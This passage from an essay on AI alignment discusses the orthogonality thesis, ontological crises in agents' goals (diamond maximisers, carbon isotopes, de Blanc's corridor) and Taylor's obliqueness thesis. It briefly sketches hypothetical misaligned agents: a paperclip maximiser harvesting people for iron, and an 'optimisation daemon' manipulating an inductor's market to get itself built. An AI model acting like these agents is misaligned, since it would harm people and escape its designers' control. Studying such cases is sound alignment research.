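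This gives some reason for hope about machines that start out unsure of their goals. But an agent working out what the pebblesorters mean by "correct" has no reason to consult the birds, even if it sees no sharp line between the two species. Parfit's man didn't start caring about Tuesdays when he saw that the boundary was arbitrary. And Petersen's argument doesn't apply to a machine whose goal, such as counting paperclips, is simple enough for its designers to write down.

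### An agent that never asks what is right

Yudkowsky thinks the paperclip maximiser decides what to do without considering what is right, so it does not dispute our view of what is right. If it instead defended a moral ranking that put paperclips above people, we might hope to win the argument, since our ranking is presumably easier to justify.

A paperclip maximiser needs to know how many paperclips each action would produce and which action would produce the most. These are factual questions, and it can answer them without using the words "good", "better" or "ought". When it takes a person apart for the iron in their blood, it has concluded, perhaps correctly, that doing so will produce more paperclips, not that human life is worthless.

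A paperclip maximiser also doesn't check whether its goal is justified when it rewrites itself. If it ends up with another program for making paperclips, we learn which program makes the most paperclips but nothing about which goals are justified. Yudkowsky says this is why the orthogonality thesis does not imply that morality is relative. Someone can believe that torture is objectively wrong and also that a machine could be built to ignore that fact.

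The reply shows that the machine's behaviour is coherent, and therefore that such a machine is possible, but not that the minds people are likely to build would work this way. A machine that learned from human conversation how to make decisions might use words like "better" and "ought" in its own planning, and a moral argument could then at least affect its plans.

Those who believe that moral knowledge always motivates can also reply that nobody truly understands "wrong" unless they feel some pull to avoid what is wrong. The paperclip maximiser would then not understand the word, however well it used it. But this reply makes the second premise of their argument much harder to defend. The machine could predict the verdict of every moral philosopher and plan better than any human without understanding "wrong" in this demanding sense. Defenders of the argument would need some other reason to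 think that becoming more intelligent would ever make it understand.

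## What happens to a goal when physics shows that its object was misdescribed?

A paperclip maximiser that studies metallurgy or moral philosophy may change its plans, but it still knows what a paperclip is, so its goal means what it meant before. Physics could be different, because it can change an agent's *ontology*, the list of things and properties the agent uses to describe both the world and its goal. If better physics removes an item used in the goal, the agent has to work out what the goal now means, or whether it still means anything.

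Peter de Blanc named this problem an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can't score any outcome until it finds something in the new model to treat as temperature.

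The search for the goal's object in the new ontology can end in three ways. The goal may carry over, just as someone who wants a warm house still wants one after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The goal may become ambiguous, because the new ontology divides something the old one treated as a single kind. Or the thing the agent wanted may turn out not to exist, so that every action scores the same.

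### Diamonds and isotopes

Yudkowsky chose diamond to illustrate the problem because it seems easy to define. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* sets the task of specifying a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given a computer too large to physically exist. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

Suppose a diamond maximiser knows chemistry but has never heard of neutrons, so it treats all carbon as one substance. Then it discovers isotopes. Ordinary carbon-12 has six neutrons per atom, while carbon-14 has eight, which makes it heavier and radioactive. Both form the same bonds. Plan X would yield 100 units of carbon-12 diamond, and plan Y would yield 60 units each of carbon-12 and carbon-14 diamond.

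| Rule | Score of plan X | Score of plan Y | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all carbon | 100 | 120 | Y |
| Count only carbon-12 | 100 | 60 | X |
| Count carbon-14 at half | 100 | 90 | X |

If a unit of carbon-14 is worth a fraction w of a unit of carbon-12, plan Y scores 60 + 60w and beats plan X when w is more than 2/3. The agent could measure the mass of carbon-14 to twenty decimal places without learning what w should be. All three rules agree with every judgement the agent made before the discovery.

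Sometimes another fact makes the choice of rule unimportant. Yudkowsky's full definition also counts how long each atom spends in a diamond. Half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so over a million years plan Y's carbon-14 would add less than 1 per cent to the score of its carbon-12. The agent would then choose plan X under all three rules. But it would still have to choose a rule for carbon-13, which doesn't decay.

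Yudkowsky's definition allows a carbon atom to have any number of neutrons, so every isotope of carbon counts. He could include that clause only because he knew about isotopes. A designer in 1900 could not have written it, and designers today have the same problem with any distinction that nobody has drawn yet.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* compares the diamond maximiser's question to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We formed our idea of a person from whole human minds. We now know that human minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of them. We could agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care about the chimpanzee.

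The diamond maximiser might treat the choice between rules as ordinary uncertainty and give each rule some probability. This works if its goal is to make whatever its programmers meant by "diamond", because there may be a fact about what they meant and the agent can ask them. Arbital recommends asking them rather than averaging the rules, but warns that the agent's idea of a programmer may also depend on its old physics, in which case it might not know whom to ask. If the goal is just the old definition, with no reference to anyone's intentions, there is no fact about which rule is right for the agent to be uncertain about.

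One reader of that entry thought the difficulty came from writing the definition of diamond by hand. An agent that had learned what a programmer is from experience could use the same method to find programmers in its new physics. This is a good reason to expect the agent to recognise most diamonds after the discovery, but it doesn't settle every case. Natural diamonds are so old that they contain practically no carbon-14, so an agent that learned the concept from them would have no example showing whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

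### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc tries to replace this sort of choice with a calculation. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a new state that depends partly on chance, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The agent has a utility function U for the states of its old model, and needs one for the states of a new model it now thinks is more accurate.

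He therefore looks for a map φ that sends each new state s to a set of probabilities over the old states t. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that correspond to it:

new utility of s = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t), summed over the old states t.

Many maps are possible, and de Blanc prefers the one that makes each model best approximate the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that result back, we should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. He adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and has a program search for the maps with the smallest total.

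His test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four positions. It wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five positions. The best map from ten runs of the program matches each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The translated goal gives 1 point for standing at the right-hand end and nothing anywhere else, as most people would expect.

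The result is less obvious if we change the agent's goal. Suppose it had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. By de Blanc's map, it should now value the second position at 1 and the middle position at about 0.5. But someone who wanted to be exactly one step from the left-hand end would value the middle position at 0. The 0.5 depends on de Blanc's decision to match states by how similarly they behave. The same decision would probably lead a diamond maximiser to count every isotope of carbon, since they behave almost identically in chemistry.

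De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large ontologies. It covers only finite models, and he leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, or if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths. An agent like AIXI, whose goal concerns only its own inputs, would avoid the crisis, since a reward counter shows the same number whatever its atoms are made of. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about the world outside it.

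### When the object does not exist

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a machine whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance. Later it gains a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that they have no souls.

Like the agent that wanted an even and odd number of apples, the machine can keep pursuing its goal as long as it isn't certain that souls don't exist. Suppose it still gives them a one-in-a-billion chance of existing. One campaign would save 1,000 souls if there are any, another would save 500, and every outcome without souls scores zero. The expected scores are 1,000 and 500 billionths of a soul. The evidence has shrunk both scores by the same factor, so the machine still prefers the first campaign by two to one, as it did when it was sure that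 souls existed.

Arbital describes a stranger case, a diamond maximiser that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal the nucleus, the simplest explanation it can accept is that a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the maximiser's camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. It behaves just like an agent that understands nuclear physics but cares only about carbon atoms that have no parts.

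In both cases the final goal survives the discovery, but the builders' plan fails because they wanted real diamonds, or whatever good they hoped the churches would do.

### Tegmark's doubt about final goals

Tegmark suspects that almost any goal could fail in the same way as the goal of saving souls. A machine told to make human life as meaningful as possible might discover that "meaningful" has no definite meaning. He also notes that people often change their goals as they learn, and sees no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. He compares the goal we give a machine to the "goal" of our genes, which is to make copies of themselves. We came to understand that goal, and we now use contraceptives to avoid serving it.

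The comparison with genes doesn't show an agent giving up a final goal. As Tegmark himself says, our loyalty is to our feelings, not to the genetic goal behind them, so people who use contraceptives are pursuing the goals they have always had. The example is better evidence that builders may fail to instil the goal they intend.

His more original argument comes from physics. Leaving quantum effects aside, he thinks a well-defined final goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, but time may not have an end. More than a googolplex of arrangements are possible, and the vast majority contain no stars, planets or people. Human preferences give little guidance on which of these is better. Words such as "happy" and "beautiful" come from our evolutionary history, and a superintelligent machine might be unable to define them rigorously.

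Tegmark concludes that the only programmable goals certain to stay well defined are those stated purely in physical quantities. His examples include entropy, the computing capacity of the universe, and the fraction of all matter in the form of a particular organism. He sees no reason to think any such goal would keep humanity alive, because we are unlikely to be the best solution to a neatly stated physics problem.

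This sets a very high standard for a goal. An agent needs to compare the outcomes it might bring about, and it can often do so even if its goal is undefined for most possible universes. The diamond maximiser could easily have chosen between two plans that yielded only carbon-12. The exemption for physical quantities is also less secure than it sounds. Atoms once seemed as basic as anything in physics, and a goal stated in terms of today's particles could have the same problem if later physicists replace them.

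### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that other thing in the same way. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, and want the outside world to be warm whether or not they feel it. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and some people despair because they think this means the universe contains no real heat. Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude instead that heat is real and consists of moving particles, and that they have as much of it as they ever had.

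He presents this as advice and doesn't claim that every mind would follow it. An agent might decide that only heat without parts was worth having and erase its love of warmth. Its values would then be consistent, and it would have no wish to change back. An agent that kept valuing warmth would be just as consistent. A confused agent can't decide between these outcomes using only its knowledge of physics and its desire for consistency, so the same discovery could lead to either.

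The rule is harder to apply when one word has covered several things. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of fireplaces as a single kind of warmth, they would have to decide whether to go on valuing one, the other or both.

It can also matter where the goal came from. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who valued caloric might look for the nearest thing that exists, which could be electricity. Arbital suggests going back instead to the feelings about warmth that came before the mistaken theory, and finding something real to attach them to. It suggests the same approach for a person who believed that goodness is whatever God wants and then stopped believing in God. But this works only for a mind that had earlier feelings or values to go back to, and a machine with a hand-written utility function for caloric has none.

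### How people cope

In December 2012, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, asked how people cope when their model of the world changes. His post *Ontological crisis in humans* begins with a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces the robot's model of the world, which contains ordinary objects like coins and chairs, with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function needs a list of such objects as input and the new model has none.

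People who learn particle physics can still pursue their goals. Dai thinks this is because we never really replace our everyday model, in which the world consists of oneself, other people and mere matter. We keep it, along with the values that depend on it, and consult physics when it is useful. As one reader commented, learning that apples consist of atoms doesn't make them harder to eat. Similarly, we can avoid hurting someone without having to say which movements of particles amount to pain.

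Dai doubts that this will always work. In our everyday model, each person has one body and clear boundaries, so the model would give little guidance to somebody with a vast number of copies, or to a group of minds that had merged. He also wonders whether there is any principled way to translate our values into physics. If there isn't, he says, nihilism may deserve more respect than it usually gets. Another reader answered that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few. The diamond maximiser has this problem, since each rule in the table fits everything it valued before.

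LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Dai disagrees, because removing God from the list of things that exist leaves oneself, other people and matter still on it. The disagreement shows that a discovery can overturn someone's life while barely changing their ontology, whereas learning quantum mechanics changes their ontology but has little effect on their life.

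### Translating concepts between world models

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study mathematically when a concept in one model of the world must have a counterpart in another. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some set of observations but explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's concepts, whatever his are.

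Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the answer with the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Given two well-separated portions of the gas, you can work out the temperature from either one alone. Once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about one portion by examining the other. They prove that any concept with both properties can be recovered from Bob's model, and that no other concept is guaranteed to be.

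Bob's variables have to account for everything the two portions have in common, including temperature, so they must determine the temperature. In the other direction, Bob might use a complete description of one portion as his hidden variable. Alice can be sure of recovering her concept from that only if one portion is enough to reveal it. The result still holds approximately when the two properties hold only approximately.

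This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, because if its quantum model makes the same predictions about the portions of gas, that model must contain temperature in some form. The theorem is less helpful for carbon-14, because it covers only observations about which the two models agree. Old chemistry and nuclear physics agree about how carbon bonds but disagree about how much its atoms can weigh and whether they decay. Wentworth and Lorell also say that concepts with both properties don't always exist.

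Another formal definition seems to favour one of the three rules, adding the isotopes together. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear translation between ontologies as a function that turns the new model's description of any situation into the old model's description of it. If the old model would have described both isotopes simply as carbon, adding them together is a translation in this sense, and ignoring carbon-14 is not. But the definition only concerns descriptions, so the agent can accept that its old model would have called carbon-14 "carbon" and still question whether it wants any.

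There is some evidence that today's neural networks develop similar concepts. *SEMASIA* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of vision models' internal representations, reports that different models' representations often share a geometric structure. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes methods for learning a common space that connects different models without altering them. These findings make it more plausible that concepts can usually be translated. They are weaker evidence about translation between today's physics and a much better one, since the networks were learning about the same familiar world.

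*The Specification Trap* (2025) discusses concepts that split in two after training. Its example is a system that learned to value transparency, meaning clear explanations of its reasoning. Once systems can invent convincing explanations, a clear explanation need not be a true one. The original training doesn't determine whether the system should value clarity or truth, because the distinction didn't exist at the time. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle about automating translation. If a good translation requires an understanding of human values, and the training examples are all answers to factual questions, it is unclear where that understanding would come from.

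### Does an agent lose its goal or translate it?

Jessica Taylor argues from ontological change that intelligence and goals are connected. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and it is most natural to state an agent's utility function in terms of its own ontology, so some combinations of intelligence and goals are more natural than others. Paperclips, for example, seem most natural as a goal for a mind of roughly human intelligence. A much simpler mind would lack the concept, and a much more intelligent one might find it an awkward way to divide up the world. Taylor thinks this connection refutes Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, and that it may threaten the weak form too if some goals don't fit any realistic ontology. She finds the existing methods of translating goals between ontologies, including de Blanc's, unsatisfying.

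The alien-payment argument shows where she has a point. A worker whom aliens pay for diamonds would also want to know whether carbon-14 counts, but could ask the aliens or send them a sample. An agent that wants diamonds for their own sake has nobody to ask, so it faces a difficulty that the paid worker doesn't, and this is a problem for the strong form.

The question may be easy to settle, however. Goal preservation gives the agent a reason to choose a rule that matches its old judgements wherever those were clear, because a rule that rejected carbon-12 would leave it with far less diamond by its present standard. The old goal gives it no reason to prefer one of the rules that pass this test over another, but the agent could pick one at random, or take whichever is easiest to compute, and it would still turn planets into diamond.

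De Blanc suggests that, before switching an agent on, programmers could translate its utility function into every ontology it might come to hold. This would protect the goal only from the discoveries they had allowed for.

A more realistic ontology can still include paperclips. Arbital points out that a practical agent would describe the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. A paperclip maximiser has to think about wire and factories to make anything, and a paperclip is easy to describe at that level. Nobody yet has a formal theory of how an agent should reason across these levels, so Taylor's doubts are not fully answered.

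William Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, makes a stronger claim than Taylor's. He argues that a machine capable of pioneering science would have to be open to changes in its values, and that one rigid enough to stick to paperclips would be too limited to understand us or to exploit an unexpected discovery. This assumes that an agent willing to replace its physics must also be willing to replace its goals. An agent with a rule for translating its goal could accept new physics and keep the goal, just as chemists accepted isotopes without losing interest in diamonds.

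Taylor's argument therefore somewhat weakens the strong form, but it doesn't show that intelligent agents lose their goals. Its best support is what might happen over many discoveries. After each one, the agent would choose a rule that agreed with its previous goal in every clear case but settled some unclear cases arbitrarily. After a hundred such choices, it might be making something that its first version would not have called diamond. Two agents that began with the same goal could also end up with very different ones, which fits the obliqueness thesis better than the convergence thesis. Taylor's other reasons for doubting that goals and beliefs are separate don't depend on physics.

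### Which goals would last?

If better physics narrows the range of goals, it does so by favouring those that are easy to restate. A goal about the agent's own inputs hardly needs restating. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a formal account of agents that revise their beliefs about causes, treats utility as a separate variable and suggests that we can reasonably assume the agent observes it directly. Goals about quantities like temperature, which appear in many models, should also be easy to restate. The pebblesorters' goal is only partly safe, because a discovery in physics might raise doubts about what counts as a single pebble, even though it could not make 91 prime.

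Moral goals have no advantage when the physical description of the world changes. "Person", "suffering" and "fairness" are harder to identify in a description of particles than "diamond" is, so there are probably more unclear cases to settle. A goal about entropy would be more likely to survive a scientific revolution than a goal about kindness.

Even a perfect way to translate moral concepts into a new physics would serve cruel agents as well as kind ones. An agent that wants to minimise suffering and an agent that wants to maximise it both have to work out what suffering is, and any definition that lets one agent keep its goal will do the same for the other.

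## Can a mind's goals be separated from its beliefs?

The diamond maximiser had to reinterpret its goal when it learned about isotopes, but we could still identify the part that held the goal. The orthogonality thesis is easiest to believe about agents like this, because we can imagine improving their beliefs, P, indefinitely while leaving their utility function, U, alone. If a mind has no goal-holding part that stays the same as its beliefs improve, it is less clear what it would mean for it to become more intelligent and keep its goal.

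Jessica Taylor doubts that minds in general have a separate part for goals. In 2024 she put forward the obliqueness thesis as an alternative to two simpler views. One is Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim, in Arbital's wording, that an agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal". The other is *diagonality*, a word Taylor takes from the philosopher Nick Land for the view that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Diagonality goes further than the convergence thesis, which allows a small set of final goals.

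Bostrom's graph has intelligence on the vertical axis and goals on the horizontal one. An orthogonal agent could move straight up, becoming more intelligent without changing its goals. If diagonality were true, all agents would move towards the same goals as they became more intelligent. Taylor expects their goals to change too, but thinks that agents with different starting points need not end up with the same ones. She rejects diagonality because the standard theory of rationality allows two ideally rational agents to have different utility functions, and to disagree forever about claims that nobody can test.

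Taylor reads the strong form as a claim that the shortest program for an agent should be about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a program for its goal. But a goal can reuse parts of the intelligence program. Suppose a planning program has a million lines and already includes a test for prime numbers. A goal of building prime heaps could use that test and might add only ten lines, while a goal that needed a concept the planner lacked might add thousands. If shorter programs are more likely to arise, the first goal is more likely than the second. This is a good argument about which combinations are likely, but it is weaker against the strong form as Yudkowsky words it, because reusing code for one goal doesn't make another goal more difficult.

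### Two descriptions of one choice

Another of Taylor's arguments uses *belief/value duality*, the idea that we can change our description of an agent's beliefs, make a matching change to its values, and still predict the same choices. She credits the AI researcher Abram Demski with presenting the general idea earlier.

Suppose an agent thinks two worlds are equally likely and has to choose between actions A and B. Action A is worth 4 in the first world and 0 in the second, while B is worth 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The agent chooses A. Now suppose we double the weight of the first world and halve all the utilities there.

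| Description | Probabilities of the two worlds | Utilities of A | Utilities of B | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 and 1/2 | 4 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Altered | 2/3 and 1/3 | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 2 | 4/3 | 1 |

The agent still chooses A. In general, we can multiply the probability of each world by any positive number m, which can differ between worlds, and divide the utilities in that world by m. This leaves each product P × U unchanged. We then divide the new probabilities by their total, N (1.5 in the example), so that they add up to 1. This divides the expected utility of every action by N, so it can't change their order.

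Taylor infers that the orthogonality thesis is probably false. Nobody thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence, so if beliefs and values are interchangeable, values probably aren't independent of it either.

To test this inference, suppose the agent sees evidence that is three times as likely in the second world as in the first. In the original description, the probabilities become 1/4 and 3/4, and the expected utilities become 1 for A and 1.75 for B. In the altered one, the probabilities become 2/5 and 3/5, and the expected utilities become 0.8 and 1.4. The agent switches to B in both descriptions, while its utilities stay fixed. The descriptions will also agree on its choice after any other evidence, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of each world by the same factor in each. Duality therefore shows that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking at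 its choices, but it gives no reason to think that learning changes the values.

Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments. She anticipates the reply that the utilities and starting probabilities could stay fixed while everything else changes, but doubts that real minds divide so neatly into fixed and changing parts.

The altered description can also be odd. Suppose A is a mine and B is a factory, both produce paperclips, and the hill contains ore only in the first world. In the original description the agent simply wants paperclips, but in the altered one it cares half as much about a paperclip if the hill contains ore. We could rule this out by assuming that a paperclip is worth the same to the agent in every world. That is a sensible assumption, but we can't infer it from the agent's choices, because both descriptions fit them.

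Taylor regards the alien-payment argument as a case of duality. A worker who wants money and believes that aliens pay for paperclips acts much like an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, so the worker's belief plays the same role as the agent's value. But the worker would stop if the aliens went bankrupt. The two would act alike whatever the evidence only if the worker were certain that the aliens would always pay, and that belief would then work just like a final goal because no evidence could change it.

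The same is true of Taylor's suggestion that we could describe all agents as maximising a single quantity and differing only in their beliefs about what that quantity is. A saint and a paperclip maximiser would then both pursue "the good", but the paperclip maximiser would be certain that the good consists of paperclips, and nothing it learned could persuade it otherwise.

### Probability and desire in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework

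In the standard derivation of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent chooses between gambles whose odds are given in advance. In the framework of Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, the agent instead ranks propositions by how welcome each would be as news, and we work out both its probabilities and its desires from that ranking. The post *Probability is real and value is complex* argues that this is closer to how people think, because we find it easier to compare events than complete descriptions of the world. The same ranking can also fit more than one set of probabilities, whereas the standard derivation fixes them from the start.

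To see how much room there is, let V(X) be the desirability of a proposition X, and give no news at all a desirability of 0. We can choose a number c and make two replacements:

P(X) becomes P(X) × (1 + cV(X)), and V(X) becomes V(X) / (1 + cV(X)).

The ranking stays the same as long as none of the new probabilities is negative. Suppose a farmer thinks a harvest is equally likely to succeed or fail, and gives success a desirability of 0.5 and failure −0.5. If c is 1, the new values describe a second farmer, who thinks success is 75 per cent likely and gives it a desirability of 1/3 and failure −1. The second farmer is more optimistic and would mind failure much more, but both farmers rank possible news in the same order.

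If some piece of news had a desirability of −2, this change would give it a negative probability. So if news can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, the only value of c that works is 0, and the ranking determines the probabilities. Whether beliefs and values separate cleanly in this framework depends on whether the agent's utilities have limits. If they do, the two farmers will still agree after either learns that something is true, so, like Taylor's example, this ambiguity doesn't show that learning changes values.

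In this framework, a paperclip maximiser's wish for a mine is one of its desires, so its values can seem to change whenever it finds rock that looks worth mining. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates such desires from an agent's "intrinsic utility function", which corresponds to its final goals.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend the framework so that agents can refine their values as well as their beliefs. They prove a counterpart, for values, of the theorem that information is worth having, and show that when both players refine their values, a zero-sum game typically becomes one from which both can gain. For example, two cooks quarrelling over an orange may work out that one wants only the peel and the other only the juice. An agent could therefore welcome some kinds of value change instead of guarding against them all.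 But a paperclip maximiser might also benefit from deciding how much it cares about bent paperclips, without coming to care about anything other than paperclips.

### What behaviour reveals about goals

Stuart Armstrong and the AI researcher Sören Mindermann found a more serious ambiguity in 2018, which arises when an agent may be irrational. They divide an agent into a *planner*, which turns goals into behaviour, and a *reward function*, which represents its goals. Suppose that Biko always builds heaps of 91. He may want such heaps and be good at getting what he wants. He may hate them but always act against his own goals. Or he may want nothing and build them out of fixed habit. Each explanation can predict everything he does.

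Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The strange explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour, whereas a true account of a human being, with all our biases, is probably more complicated. To infer somebody's goals, we need assumptions about which of their actions are mistakes, and we can't get those from behaviour alone.

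This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a machine to learn human values by watching people. It is less serious for the orthogonality thesis, because an agent's engineers can look inside it. A chess program may store its goal in a clearly labelled part of its code, even if its opponents could never prove from its moves that its goal is to win.

### Reasoners with limited computing power

Taylor puts more weight on the fact that no real agent can calculate expected utilities exactly in a complicated world. She argues that weak minds start with inconsistent preferences and become more consistent as they improve. Suppose a pebblesorter prefers a heap of 23 to one of 29, a heap of 29 to one of 31, and a heap of 31 to one of 23. If it has a heap of 23, it will give up a spare pebble to swap it for a heap of 31, another to swap that for a heap of 29, and a third to swap that for a heap of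 23. It has lost three pebbles and gained nothing. A more intelligent pebblesorter would notice this and drop one of these preferences.

Taylor concludes that intelligence and values are connected, since it is awkward to combine high intelligence with muddled preferences or low intelligence with perfectly consistent ones. She thinks this refutes the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and casts doubt on the weak form.

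The example fits the obliqueness thesis well. The pebblesorter will end up liking heaps of 23, 29 or 31 best, depending on which preference it reverses, so two pebblesorters that began with the same muddled preferences could end up with different favourites. But the pressure to be consistent affects only the form of an agent's preferences. An agent that always prefers more paperclips to fewer already has a consistent goal, however badly it calculates. It would need better plans, but consistency would give it no reason to change its goal. On the other side, one of Taylor's readers cautioned that even if every rational agent must have some utility function, something else might still restrict what that function can be.

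Taylor's favourite model of a limited reasoner is *logical induction*, an algorithm that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016. It gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, a logical inductor can start with a high probability that 91 is prime and lower it after finding that 91 is 7 × 13, whereas AIXI would have had the right answer from the start.

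The algorithm runs a market in which computer programs bet on statements. A share in "91 is prime" pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the algorithm's probability for the statement. If the price is 60 cents, a program that can divide by 7 will sell. A theorem prover eventually settles the bet, and programs that bet well gain money and influence. The algorithm could in principle run on a real computer, but is far too slow to be practical.

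Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, so the market never settles the bets on them, and different inductors can give them different probabilities forever. Taylor takes this as evidence against diagonality. But further thought can still change these probabilities. Suppose shares in statement X cost 70 cents and shares in statement Y cost 50 cents. If the theorem prover then shows that X implies Y, a program can sell X, buy Y and keep 20 cents at no risk. Programs will make this trade until Y costs at least as much as X. Both might end up at 60 cents, but other prices are possible. The inductor also can't treat these probabilities as immune to reflection, because it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable.

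Taylor then imagines adding a symbol for utility to the language in which the inductor reasons. As the inductor reasoned, its beliefs about the utility of different outcomes would become more consistent. Its values would change, but they wouldn't have to end up the same as another inductor's.

This depends on leaving the utility symbol partly undefined. If the designers define utility as the number of paperclips, the inductor will get better at estimating that number, and its goal will stay the same. The reader who cautioned about utility functions also objected that if an undecidable statement affects which action best achieves a goal, the problem is one of tractability, which the strong form already allows for. Logical induction is therefore a better model of the diamond maximiser deciding what to do about carbon-14 than of an agent whose goal is fully defined. Taylor could fairly answer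 that few goals are so well defined.

She also doubts that designers could keep beliefs and goals apart in a very powerful machine. A system that searches through vast numbers of programs may find one that is an agent with its own goal, and this *optimisation daemon* may take over. For example, a program in a logical inductor's market might manipulate prices to get someone to build it in the real world. A reader replied that a competent agent could build defences against daemons, so something close to its original goal would survive. Neither can point to a machine powerful enough to test this.

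### Human reflection and human brains

Thinking also seems to change human values in ways that are hard to describe as learning facts. Taylor observes that people who have thought a lot about certain puzzles are more likely to accept some unintuitive answers. Suppose you believe you could survive only if you kept the same atoms. You then learn that swapping one atom for an identical one makes no physical difference, and you stop caring which atoms you have. Taylor says that more intelligent agents notice more symmetries like this and tend to adjust their values to respect them. She finds it hard to see how these agents could just be updating on evidence while their values stay constant.

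There are at least two other ways to describe what happened to you. You may have wanted to survive all along and been wrong about what survival requires, as the pebblesorters were wrong about 91. Or you may have wanted both to keep your atoms and to treat like cases alike, and the second wish was stronger. A paperclip maximiser needn't have that second wish. It could see every similarity between a paperclip and a staple, both bent pieces of wire, and still care only about paperclips. The people who spend years on these puzzles may also have been unusual before they began.

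Taylor's point about brains is harder to answer. She sees no sign that the human brain has separate parts for beliefs and values, with the values never affected by reflection. Even a part that seems to hold values may resemble a Q-learning program, which learns a single number for each action, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. Suppose one lever gives a food pellet 80 per cent of the time and another gives two pellets 40 per cent of the time. Both have an expected reward of 0.8 pellets, so a program that stored only this number would have no separate record of how likely the food was and how much there would be.

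Language makes it harder to separate people's goals from their beliefs. People form values partly by talking and reading about them, and moral argument can change what they do as well as what they say. A person may also alternate between saying they help others for selfish reasons and saying they look after themselves in order to help others, with little change in behaviour. Taylor concludes that if the orthogonality thesis is true, humans may lack values of the kind it describes. That would be a serious problem for copying human values into a machine, but it wouldn't prevent someone from building a machine with a simpler goal.

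### Intelligence that evolved with values

Francis Heylighen, who studies evolution and cybernetics, explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* why living minds might mix goals with beliefs. An animal's sense of taste makes it spit out a bitter berry before any poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms *vicarious selectors*, because they stand in for natural selection. The bitterness is a value, because it is unpleasant, and also a prediction that the berry may be harmful. Heylighen argues that vision works similarly, picking out dangers and opportunities and ignoring most of the background.

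Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs values to judge what is relevant. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, far too many to examine, and the real world offers many more possibilities. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have to consider termites, meteorites, software bugs and every other possible obstacle, along with every way of removing each one. He says this makes any realistic utility function physically impossible to compute, and that forcing a machine to maximise one would also make it less flexible and less creative.

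His numbers do rule out exhaustive search, but an agent can pursue a single goal without it. AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, and its only reward was the result of each game. It learned which moves to consider because considering them helped it win. A paperclip maximiser could learn to ignore most meteorites in the same way, and its sense of relevance would then consist of instrumental goals. Heylighen can answer that chess has fixed rules and the real world doesn't. That is a reason to expect a single-minded machine to be harder to train, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

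In humans, goals may also shape beliefs. *Toward a cognitive science of beliefs* discusses psychological and evolutionary evidence that seems to imply that the mind is built to form useful beliefs, which aren't always true. If goals do shape beliefs in this way, it is harder to find a store of knowledge in the brain that is independent of the person's goals, but this wouldn't show whether those goals would change if the person's beliefs became more accurate.

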